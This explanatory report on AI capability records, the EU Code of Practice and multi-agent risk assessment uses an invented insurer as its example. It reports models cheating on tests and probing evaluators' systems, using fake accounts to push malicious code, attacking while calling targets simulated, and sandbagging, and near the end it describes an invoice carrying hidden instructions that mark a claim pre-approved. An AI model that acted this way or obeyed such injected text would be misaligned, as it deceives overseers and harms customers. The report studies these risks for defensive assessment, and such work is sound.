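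Later studies suggest that scoring explains many of the jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predict text. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level and then improved, even when scored on a continuous scale. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, the researchers could use this to predict whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have the ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

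A developer should therefore forecast a measure that changes early, such as the success rate per step, and use it to estimate when the model will be able to complete whole tasks. The developer should also record whether the model completes the whole task, because the harm often depends on it. For example, an attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network does not gain access.

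The record should also give the number of attempts. A model that gets 60% of steps right completes about six claims in a thousand, so a test of 100 claims would more likely than not show no successes. Even a model with a true success rate of 3% would fail every claim in about one such test in twenty. A later reader can use the finding "no successes in 100 attempts", but "the model cannot settle claims" overstates it.

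### What developers promise under the EU Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to help developers of general-purpose models meet their duties under the AI Act. The Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signing is voluntary and that signatories can show compliance by following the Code. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the part on safety, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

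That part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must also look for other risks. The invented insurer has no duties under the chapter, although the developer of its model may well have some.

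A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it manages risk across its models. The framework must state when the signatory will run quick, lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access to a model. The signatory must review the framework at least every 12 months after a model's release, and earlier if there is reason to think the framework no longer works.

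**Risk tiers and forecasts.** For each of the four risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current ability. The signatory then estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A forecast based only on completed tasks could easily come too late, for the reason the table above illustrates.

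When the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer that has been surprised before should therefore leave a wider margin.

**Evaluations.** Fixed tests mainly find behaviours their designers anticipated, so the chapter also requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Evaluators must make a serious effort to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation). They must match the skill of a likely attacker and the conditions in which customers will use the model, including the tools it will have. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

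**Tools and other AI systems.** An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk that signatories take into account. It mentions tools and other AI systems in several places:

- Under capabilities: "capabilities to use tools, including 'computer use'".
- Under tendencies: "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" and "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems".
- Under the model's circumstances: "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" and "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems".

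These entries make interaction something to consider, but they do not specify how a developer should examine it. The chapter does not define collusion or prescribe a test with several agents, and it covers models rather than the systems that companies build from them. A signatory could probably comply by considering collusion and giving good reasons for dismissing it. The rule on elicitation may require more in practice. If a developer plans for customers to run its model in teams of agents, a test that matches the expected use would have to involve a team.

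Before release, the signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models. In it, the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation, compares the scores with those of earlier versions and, where possible, of humans, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The AI Office can use the samples to check, for example, whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken test. The signatory must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies.

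Signatories must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification. The chapter's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, changes in how systems use the model, a near miss, and better evaluation methods. Signatories normally also send an update every six months for their most capable models, even if none of these has happened. Each update has a version number, a date and a list of changes, so readers can see when the developer learned of an ability.

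The AI Office receives the full report, but the public gets at most a summary. A company that builds on the model can ask for other documents under the Code's transparency chapter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the model's developer should supply them within 14 days. The standard form covers topics such as intended uses, technical specifications and training data, but has no heading for unexpected capabilities. The invented insurer would have to ask about those separately and run its own tests on the tasks that matter to it.

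### What a good capability record contains

In a capability record, an organisation writes down what it tested, under which conditions, and what it found. Suppose the invented insurer is considering a new model for the coverage agent that misread a storm date in the roof claim. The entries below are also invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Exact version of the model, tested 12 October |
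| Task | 200 old claims with ambiguous dates |
| Tools and access | Policy database, web search; no permission to change files |
| Effort | One attempt per claim, ten-minute limit |
| Number of agents | One |
| Expected result, written beforehand | The agent asks the customer in at least 90% of claims |
| Result | It asked in 168 claims (84%) and guessed in 23 |
| Surprise | In nine claims it looked up weather records and inferred the date |
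| Triggers for a new test | New model version, new tool, permission to change files, more agents, or a date error in a real claim |

The insurer writes down its expectation before the test because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected the result. Without that entry, nobody could later tell whether the weather search was unexpected or intended. The search might be useful, but it means the agent relies on a source that the insurer has never checked. An assessor needs to know about it, since a wrong weather record could lead to a wrong payment.

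One example is the summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of its tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The summary came out on 9 November but dates its observations to 23 September. METR explains that it had API access to the model and some information from Anthropic, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR then gives the main evidence for its view that the model was substantially better than an earlier one at tasks with checkable answers. It also notes that a later report calls the same version "Model 3 Early", which a reader might otherwise take for a different model.

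Documentation of a tendency should state how often it occurs as well as describe it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built an automated monitor to find cheating in its tests and checked it against cases that people had identified. Because the monitor can miss attempts, AISI treats its counts as minimum figures. If a monitor finds 40 attempts and catches 80% of the known cases in a comparable sample, the true number is probably nearer 50, assuming that all 40 are genuine.

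AISI discovered one unexpected behaviour because someone had misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A list of solved and unsolved tasks would have shown only an ordinary failure. Evaluators can include some impossible tasks on purpose and examine what the model does when no honest method works.

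### Why the number of agents belongs in the record

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If every agent ran for the whole period, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for a single agent. A reader could learn very little about what one agent can do in a few hours from a record that gave only the model's name and the result.

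Running many agents helps even when they never communicate. Suppose an agent solves a problem once in every thousand independent attempts. Ten attempts would give it a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, but 10,000 would make a success almost certain. Someone still has to recognise the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. A computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof, but reading "3/4" on the invented insurance claim 10,000 times would not show which month the customer meant.

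Agents that communicate can do more, because they can divide the work and build on each other's partial results. They can also spread errors, as the agents in AI Village did with the contact list. Where resources allow, a developer should record results for one agent, for many agents working separately, and for the same number working together. The difference between the separate and joint results measures the effect of interaction. Hammond and colleagues' distinction between accumulation and emergent behaviour depends on this comparison, so a single headline result is not enough to apply it.

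The record should also include a dated list of the prompts, papers and human suggestions that the agents received, which would make it easier to judge how much of the result came from the model. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work.

Going from one agent to 20 is an ordinary business decision, though few companies will run 10,000 on one problem. The EU Code lists increased computing power during use among the changes that can require a new Model Report. A deployer can apply the same rule to itself by recording the largest number of agents it has tested and testing again before exceeding that number.

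### Thresholds based on observed or expected ability

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer takes extra precautions. The Code's risk tiers are one kind, and developers also set their own. Most judgements about thresholds concern what a particular model can already do. For example, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

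A threshold can also rest on a forecast. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can reach it with a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other route is a doubling in its models' rate of improvement, which Anthropic may "observe or expect". For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

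On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the future models it expected and its general pace of improvement, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

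The argument for using expectations is that by the time a new model's test scores show faster progress, the research behind the model is finished and its successor may be well under way. Anthropic conceded in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened, and this could happen again if the threshold required proof.

Observation can also be too imprecise to show whether a developer has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already done so by 15 July. Zinner reports that the company's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". METR later estimated that the pace in October was about double the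 earlier pace, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. When the range is that wide, a developer that reports only "crossed" or "not crossed" leaves out most of what it knows.

However, expectations are harder for outsiders to check. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. A company could also abuse an expectation-based rule by always expecting to stay just below the threshold.

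A usable forecast needs a date, a range, the measure it is based on and a result that would prove it wrong. The forecaster can keep the details confidential and still give them to a regulator, as the EU Code already requires for risk tiers. Under the Code, a signatory must act when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so it may have to respond to an expected ability before anyone observes it.

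The action a developer takes when a model reaches a threshold matters as much as how the developer measures that threshold, so a capability record should name both. Otherwise nobody can check whether the developer did what it planned. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to record critical AI-development activity and to use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

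### Models that suspect they are being tested

All these records rely on a model behaving in tests as it does in use, an assumption that is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave better than usual during a test, or deliberately do worse (sandbagging) to hide a capability that would lead its developer to restrict it. The Code treats a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" as a possible source of systemic risk and requires signatories to minimise the risk of sandbagging in their evaluations.

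A model that suspects it is being tested does not always change its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness from invariance, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A fully invariant model could recognise every test and the results would still be valid. Anthropic looked for an effect of awareness by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 43% figure is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it measures something narrower. As cheema points out, it does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

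Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no dangerous behaviour. Taken at face value, this suggests with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. If the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of the runs and the evaluators relied only on the other 40, they could rule out only rates above about 7%. The correct upper limit is probably between the two, because the model may have behaved normally in many of the runs where it was suspicious. But the evaluators cannot say where without measuring how suspicion affects the model's behaviour.

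In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. Better scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

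A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also serve as an excuse for bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation, where the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models and recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves much less weight, since the model may have behaved well because it was being tested.

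Evaluators can reduce the problem in several ways, though none is sufficient alone. They can make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away. For the invented insurer's agents, old claims with personal details removed would make a better test than made-up customers with no history. Evaluators can also run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results to measure invariance directly. Researchers are also working on ways to detect sandbagging, ten of which AISI compared in a 2025 exercise.

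OpenAI also looks for misbehaviour outside formal tests by monitoring its models during training and internal use, and by running auditing agents that search for problems. Monitoring real work has an advantage over any test because the consequences are real, although a model may mistake real work for a test. But monitoring finds some problems only after they have occurred, so it cannot replace testing before release. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

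The capability record should also give the share of runs in which the model suspected a test, how that suspicion was detected, and any difference in behaviour between those runs and the others. The organisation should describe how its test differed from real use, as the Code suggests, and compare the recorded rates with its agents' behaviour in real use. If the invented insurer's coverage agent asked about 84% of ambiguous dates in testing but only 60% in live claims, it would need a new test, whatever the reason for the gap.

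## Mapping the agents and assessing how they can fail together

A capability record describes how one agent behaves alone. To assess how several agents could fail together, an organisation needs to identify which agents it runs, how each can affect the others, and what could go wrong in those interactions.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer has reorganised its home-insurance system since the roof claim. The assessment agent now checks the policy as well as estimating the loss, and a new fraud agent looks for suspicious claims. Each claim goes from the intake agent to the assessment agent, then the fraud agent, then the payment agent. The system handles 2,000 claims a day.

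An assessor can work through such a system in eight steps:

1. List the agents, with their models, tools, permissions and owners.
2. Draw every link between them, including shared files, calendars and software stores.
3. Find the governance tier, and check whether a "customer" may be someone's agent.
4. List the risk factors.
5. Match the risk factors to failure modes.
6. Judge how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do.
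7. Choose controls, and name who can put each one in place.
8. Decide whether to deploy, and record why.

Steps 4 to 7 use the causal model from Reid and colleagues' 2026 study. The same team at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covered the first part of the work in an earlier guide, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). The guide helps organisations identify and analyse failures, but leaves them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use and on how much risk they will bear.

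### Agents and links

The invented insurer's list might look like this:

| Agent | Model | Can read | Can change | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Model A, version 3 | Customers' messages, claims folder | Claims folder | Head of customer service |
| Assessment | Model A, version 3 | Policies, repair prices, claims folder | Claims folder, inspectors' calendar | Head of claims |
| Fraud | Model A, version 3 | Past claims, claims folder | Claims folder, fraud flags | Head of fraud prevention |
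| Payment | Model A, version 3 | Bank details, claims folder | Claims folder, payments | Head of finance |

The list should include each agent's exact model version because a new version can change how the whole group behaves, even if the other agents stay the same. Reid and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to retest any updated agent.

Each agent could affect every other agent, so a group of *n* agents has *n* × (*n* − 1) possible directed links. Four agents have 12, five have 20 and ten have 90, not counting shared stores. For four agents, the assessor can put the 12 links in a grid and write in each cell how the agent in that row can affect the agent in that column.

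| From / to | Intake | Assessment | Fraud | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | – | Handoff | Folder | Folder |
| Assessment | Folder | – | Handoff | Folder |
| Fraud | Folder | Folder | – | Handoff |
| Payment | Folder | Folder | Folder | – |

The insurer's designers planned only the three handoffs. The other nine links exist because all four agents can read from and write to the claims folder. If the payment agent saves a note that a customer "has been paid before without problems", the fraud agent may read it when that customer next makes a claim, although nobody designed a path from the payment agent to the fraud agent.

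Calendars can connect agents in the same way, and so can package stores, from which agents download software components. Suppose the assessment agent writes a program that calculates repair costs and saves it in the insurer's package store. If the fraud agent installs that program, both agents will repeat any mistake in its calculations. The assessor can find these links by listing who can write to and read from each calendar or package store.

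A grid works for four agents but becomes hard to read with forty. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) introduces Agentology, a graphical notation for drawing larger systems. It also works through detailed scenarios, one in an electricity grid and one in social welfare, to find behaviour that a list of components would not show. The insurer can do this on a small scale by following one difficult claim through the map and checking at each link what information the next agent would have.

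How agents are connected affects how errors spread. Bisconti and colleagues point out that densely connected agents coordinate quickly but also pass on mistakes quickly, while sparse connections slow the spread but make errors harder for the group to correct. They suggest measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents. The insurer's folder connects its agents densely, so removing unnecessary write permissions would be an easy first improvement. For example, the fraud agent may have no reason to edit the intake agent's notes.

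### Agents on the other side of the counter

The assessor next works out whether one organisation governs all the agents, several do under common rules, or nobody governs the whole environment. An agent that a vendor runs on the insurer's behalf still falls under the insurer's governance. In that case, Reid and colleagues treat the insurer and vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

Customers are harder to place on the map because a claim that arrives through a web form may come from a person, from an AI browser that fills in forms, or from a personal agent that also writes the follow-up emails. For each point where outsiders can send something in, the assessor should ask whether the insurer would notice if software had sent it. If not, the assessor should add a fifth agent to the map, marked "possible" and linked to the intake agent. The insurer cannot control that agent, so the assessor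 has to judge the insurer's own controls on the assumption that the incoming message may be wrong, automated or both.

### From conditions to failures

A risk factor, such as free-text handoffs, can produce a failure mode, such as a misunderstood date, which can have a consequence, such as a wrong payment. In Reid and colleagues' causal model, controls act at different points along this path:

- A prevention control acts before the failure, for example by making agents exchange dates in a fixed format.
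- A recovery control detects a failure under way or limits its consequences, for example by holding large payments for a day.
- A foundational control supports other controls. Without a separate identity for each agent, nobody can tell which one changed a file.
- An assurance activity checks whether the other controls work, for example by inserting known errors and counting how many the system catches.

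A risk factor can contribute to several failures, and a control can reduce more than one risk. Because a system can have many risk factors and still work well, the assessor uses risk factors to decide what to examine.

Reid and colleagues list ten risk factors for systems within one organisation. These seven apply most clearly to the invented insurer:

| Risk factor | At the insurer | Failures it can cause |
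|---|---|---|
| Free-text handoffs | Intake summarises claims in prose | Communication failure, cascading error, leaked context |
| No check against the overall task | Payment sees only the fraud agent's summary | Cascading error, drift |
| One model for all agents | All four run on Model A | Cascading error, false consensus |
| Tendency to agree | The fraud agent sees the assessment agent's opinion before forming its own | False consensus, cascading error |
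| Models trained to serve one user at a time | The assessment agent handles several customers | Leaked context |
| Delegation between agents | Any agent can ask payment to act | Unauthorised delegation |
| Agents work faster than staff can review | 2,000 claims a day | Overloaded reviewers |

The 2025 report compares four typical ways of organising agents, from a system that behaves much like a single agent to a task force whose members pursue separate jobs, and finds that exposure to failures generally grows with complexity.

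### How agents fail together

In a **communication failure**, the receiving agent acts on a different understanding from the sender's. The sender may leave out a fact, or the receiver may fill a gap with a guess instead of asking. In a hypothetical example from the 2025 report, an agent managing an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the substation has been repaired and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a second blackout. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents.

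They recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in set fields instead of writing prose. Separate boxes for day and month would have removed the ambiguity of "3/4" in the roof claim. But if both boxes were compulsory, the intake agent might guess the month. The form therefore needs an "unclear" option that stops the claim until someone has asked the customer.

In a **cascading error**, one agent makes an ordinary mistake and the others build on it. The 2025 report describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. A person might have questioned a forecast ten times too high, but agents often accept what another agent gives them. Later stages can increase the damage as well as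 pass it on. It helps to compare the final result with the original task. At the insurer, this means checking each payment against what the customer sent, not against the fraud agent's summary.

**False consensus** occurs when several agents agree on a wrong answer and the organisation takes their agreement as confirmation. This can happen without any discussion between the agents if they share a weakness. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time.

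The 60% figure measures agreement between different models, so buying the fraud agent's model from another company would help but would not make its judgement fully independent. The four agents that searched for AI Village's invented contact list also ran on models from more than one company. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claim is fraudulent, two agents that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the insurer needs to know how often they are wrong about the same claims.

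Discussion can also create false consensus. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and agents that see one another's answers tend to move towards the majority. Each agent that switches makes the majority look more convincing to the next. An organisation can reduce this effect by having agents answer before they see the others' answers, or by instructing one agent to argue against the group.

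**Drift of shared understanding.** Agents adapt to one another until the words or records they share no longer match the facts. This can start without an error, even when each agent reasonably interprets what the others do. At the insurer, the intake agent might label a claim "verified" once it has all the required documents. The assessment agent might then start treating such claims as low-risk, and after some weeks the fraud agent might take "verified" to mean that somebody has confirmed the documents are genuine. Bisconti and colleagues suggest watching for signs such as more requests for clarification and inconsistent references to earlier work. The insurer can also define important labels the same way in every agent's instructions and periodically check a few "verified" claims against the original documents.

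**Leaking of context.** An agent can reveal one person's information in work for another. Most models learn to serve a single user and have no reliable way to keep track of who may know what. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which models summarised meetings with several participants and leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, despite explicit privacy instructions. If two neighbours claim for the same burst pipe, the assessment agent might mention one household's valuables in its letter to the other. Agents can also leak information jointly, when each releases a piece that is harmless on its own and someone combines the pieces. Giving the agent a fresh context for every claim is more reliable than telling it to be discreet. For bank details, the agents can work with placeholders, which ordinary software replaces with the real numbers after checking permissions.

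**Unauthorised delegation.** One agent gets another to do something the first isn't permitted to do. Suppose the intake agent, which cannot pay anyone, tries to calm an angry customer by asking the payment agent to release "the agreed goodwill payment". The payment agent has permission to pay and treats the request as approved. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the payment software should require an approval recorded in the claims system and ignore any approval that exists only in a message.

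Agents may keep running after staff stop the agent that started them, such as helpers that the assessment agent launched to price repairs. Reid and colleagues recommend that stopping an agent should also stop every agent it started, and that helpers should have time limits in case the stop signal fails. Similarly, if staff withdraw a permission halfway through a task, this should interrupt agents already using that permission.

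### How the list has changed since 2025

The 2025 report has six failure modes, some of which the same team reclassified a year later.

| 2025 report | 2026 study |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Still a failure mode |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Still a failure mode |
| Monoculture collapse (agents with similar models fail together) | Risk factor for false consensus and cascading errors |
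| Conformity bias (agents reinforce one another's errors) | Risk factor for the same two failures |
| Deficient theory of mind (agents misjudge what others know or will do) | Explanation for communication failures |
| Mixed motive dynamics (agents' separate goals produce a poor joint result) | Risk factor, listed under systems with several governing parties |

The list now has separate entries for drift, leaked context and unauthorised delegation. The newer version is easier to use before deployment because an assessor can see from the inventory that all four agents run on Model A, whereas a "monoculture collapse" becomes visible only when it happens.

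An assessor should still consult the older list. In one of its examples, a retailer's inventory agent orders large stocks of games consoles just as the pricing agent raises their price by 250%, and the consoles do not sell. Both agents received the same forecast, but neither considered how the other would respond to it. This is a failure of coordination more than communication, so an assessor who checks only the wording of messages could miss it.

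Conflicting goals can arise inside a single company too. If the insurer judges its assessment agent by speed and its fraud agent by money saved, each can improve its own score while honest customers wait longer. The 2026 study covers this case by treating departments with different interests as separate governing parties, but an assessor who reads only the chapter on single organisations might overlook it.

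### How often and how badly

Once the assessor estimates a failure mode's likelihood and consequence, the insurer can compare it with other risks. Suppose the intake agent makes a mistake in 2% of claims, or 40 a day, and each of the three later agents catches 30% of the mistakes that reach it.

If the three agents catch mistakes independently, each one misses 70% of those it checks, and 40 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 14 a day, reach customers. If all three recognise only the same 30% of mistakes, the assessment agent catches 12, the fraud and payment agents catch none of the rest, and 28 wrong claims a day get through.

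| | Independent checks | One shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Intake errs on 2% of claims | 14 a day | 28 a day |
| Intake errs on 1% of claims | 7 a day | 14 a day |

An insurer whose agents share a blind spot could therefore halve its wrong claims either by making the checks independent or by halving the mistakes at intake. Reducing intake mistakes with a better claim form may well be easier. Adding a third or fourth checking agent running on the same model would increase costs and reduce errors little, if at all.

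The true number would probably lie between the two columns, because agents built on the same model share many weaknesses but have different instructions and information. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that the later agents introduce themselves. It is meant to show which unknown matters most, in this case how much the checks overlap. The 2025 report recommends using several kinds of evidence for such estimates, including simulations and records of real operation, because no single method can establish how a group of agents will behave.

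Suppose the average mistake changes a payment by €500. The insurer would then pay between €7,000 and €14,000 a day to the wrong people or in the wrong amounts. The average doesn't show who bears the loss. Overpayments cost the insurer money, while an underpaid customer may be unable to repair a roof before winter. Rare but very large failures also need their own entries. If the agents all began using the same wrong bank account number, a whole day's payments could go to a stranger.

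### Controls, a register entry and the decision

Reid and colleagues do not prescribe controls, because the same failure can justify very different precautions. If agents drafting an internal newsletter misunderstand each other, an editor can fix the text, but a misunderstanding between the insurer's agents could send money to people who may not be able to return it.

Before adding controls, the organisation should ask whether it needs an agent at every stage. The insurer's payment step follows fixed rules, so ordinary software could check the approval and send the money. Replacing that agent would cut the possible directed links between agents from 12 to 6 and remove the agent most likely to act on an unauthorised request.

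Each control also needs someone who can put it in place. The insurer can change the forms, permissions and stopping rules within its own system. It cannot retrain Model A to be less agreeable, so it would have to ask the vendor or work around the problem. It has even less influence over a customer's agent.

A risk register is the organisation's list of known risks and what it has decided about each. If the insurer kept its payment agent for the time being, its entry for cascading errors could read:

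| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and date | R-07, 1 December 2026 |
| Failure | A wrong date, amount or cause of damage at intake leads to a wrong payment |
| Risk factors | Free-text handoffs; one model for all agents; no comparison with the original claim |
| Links | Three handoffs from intake to payment; claims folder |
| Likelihood before new controls | 14 to 28 claims a day, from tests of each agent; overlap between checks unknown |
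| Consequence | About €500 per mistake; some customers underpaid |
| Prevention | Claim form with an "unclear" option; final comparison with the customer's own documents (head of claims) |
| Recovery | One-day hold on payments above €1,000 (head of finance) |
| Foundation | Separate identity for each agent, recorded with every change (head of IT) |
| Assurance | Staff recheck 100 random claims a day (head of claims) |
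| Decision | Three-month trial; staff approve all payments above €1,000 |
| Reason | Mistakes below that amount are usually correctable; overlap must be measured before wider use |
| Reassess when | A model, agent or link changes, or staff find more than 30 wrong claims in 3,000 |
| Approved by | Chief risk officer |

The daily recheck would help show how often the checks miss the same errors. Staff would examine 3,000 claims in 30 days. If the new controls had no effect, staff would expect to find about 21 wrong claims if the checks were independent and about 42 if they shared a blind spot. Finding more than 30 would suggest that the checks miss many of the same errors or that the estimate of intake errors is too low.

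Recording the reason for a decision matters as much as recording the decision itself. Without the reason, a manager who wants to raise the €1,000 limit a year later could not tell whether somebody chose it because of evidence, caution or a software setting.

A general-purpose agent that chooses its own tasks is difficult to approve by any such procedure, because conventional assessors expect a complete list of what a system will do and nobody can write one for it. Reid and colleagues report that many agent projects never get beyond experiments for this reason. The usual solution is to restrict the agents until someone can list their actions, which suits claims handling but gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents could instead submit each plan for approval, or that an organisation could extend an agent's responsibilities as evidence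 accumulates, as it would for an apprentice. However, an organisation cannot hold an agent answerable for a mistake as it could an apprentice, so a person must remain accountable at each stage.

### The Berkeley and OWASP methods

Two other widely used approaches have different starting points. In February 2026, Madkour, Newman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which extends the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, to agents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists ways attackers can exploit agents.

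According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the Berkeley Profile is organised around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Under the profile, organisations assign each agent one of six autonomy levels, from L0 (direct human control) to L5 (full autonomy), and add oversight at L4 and L5. The profile covers risks including discrimination, privacy, misuse and loss of human control.

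The Profile's main advantage for the invented insurer is this breadth. It would prompt an assessor to check whether the fraud agent flags customers from some neighbourhoods more often than others, whereas the Gradient Institute's lists for a single organisation have no entry for discrimination. Organisations that follow the Profile also compare a group's performance with that of individual agents working on separate parts of the same task, and they test the agents' interactions in several stages. For this reason, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) places the Profile among the methods that examine both an outcome and how it came about.

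The Profile is weaker on what to do next. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive public framework for agents but criticises its treatment of shutdown, which assumes there is a single thing to stop. If an agent has given tasks and access keys to other agents, those agents keep running after it stops. The critique comes from the creator of a competing set of controls, but an assessor can test the point by asking what would keep running if staff switched off the insurer's assessment agent. The critique also argues that the Profile still focuses on single models, an approach the Profile itself treats as insufficient. This criticism is fairer to the Profile's controls than to its advice on testing, which does cover groups of agents.

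OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes 17 threats, mostly from an attacker's point of view. These include false data planted in an agent's memory, manipulated messages between agents and stolen agent identities. Its users answer a series of questions, starting with whether an agent chooses its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. They assess the single agent first and then consider how a weakness might spread.

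With this list, the insurer would probably find an attack that the 2025 Gradient report deliberately leaves out. A customer could upload a repair invoice containing hidden instructions for the intake agent to mark the claim as pre-approved. An assessor looking only for honest misunderstandings might never consider it.

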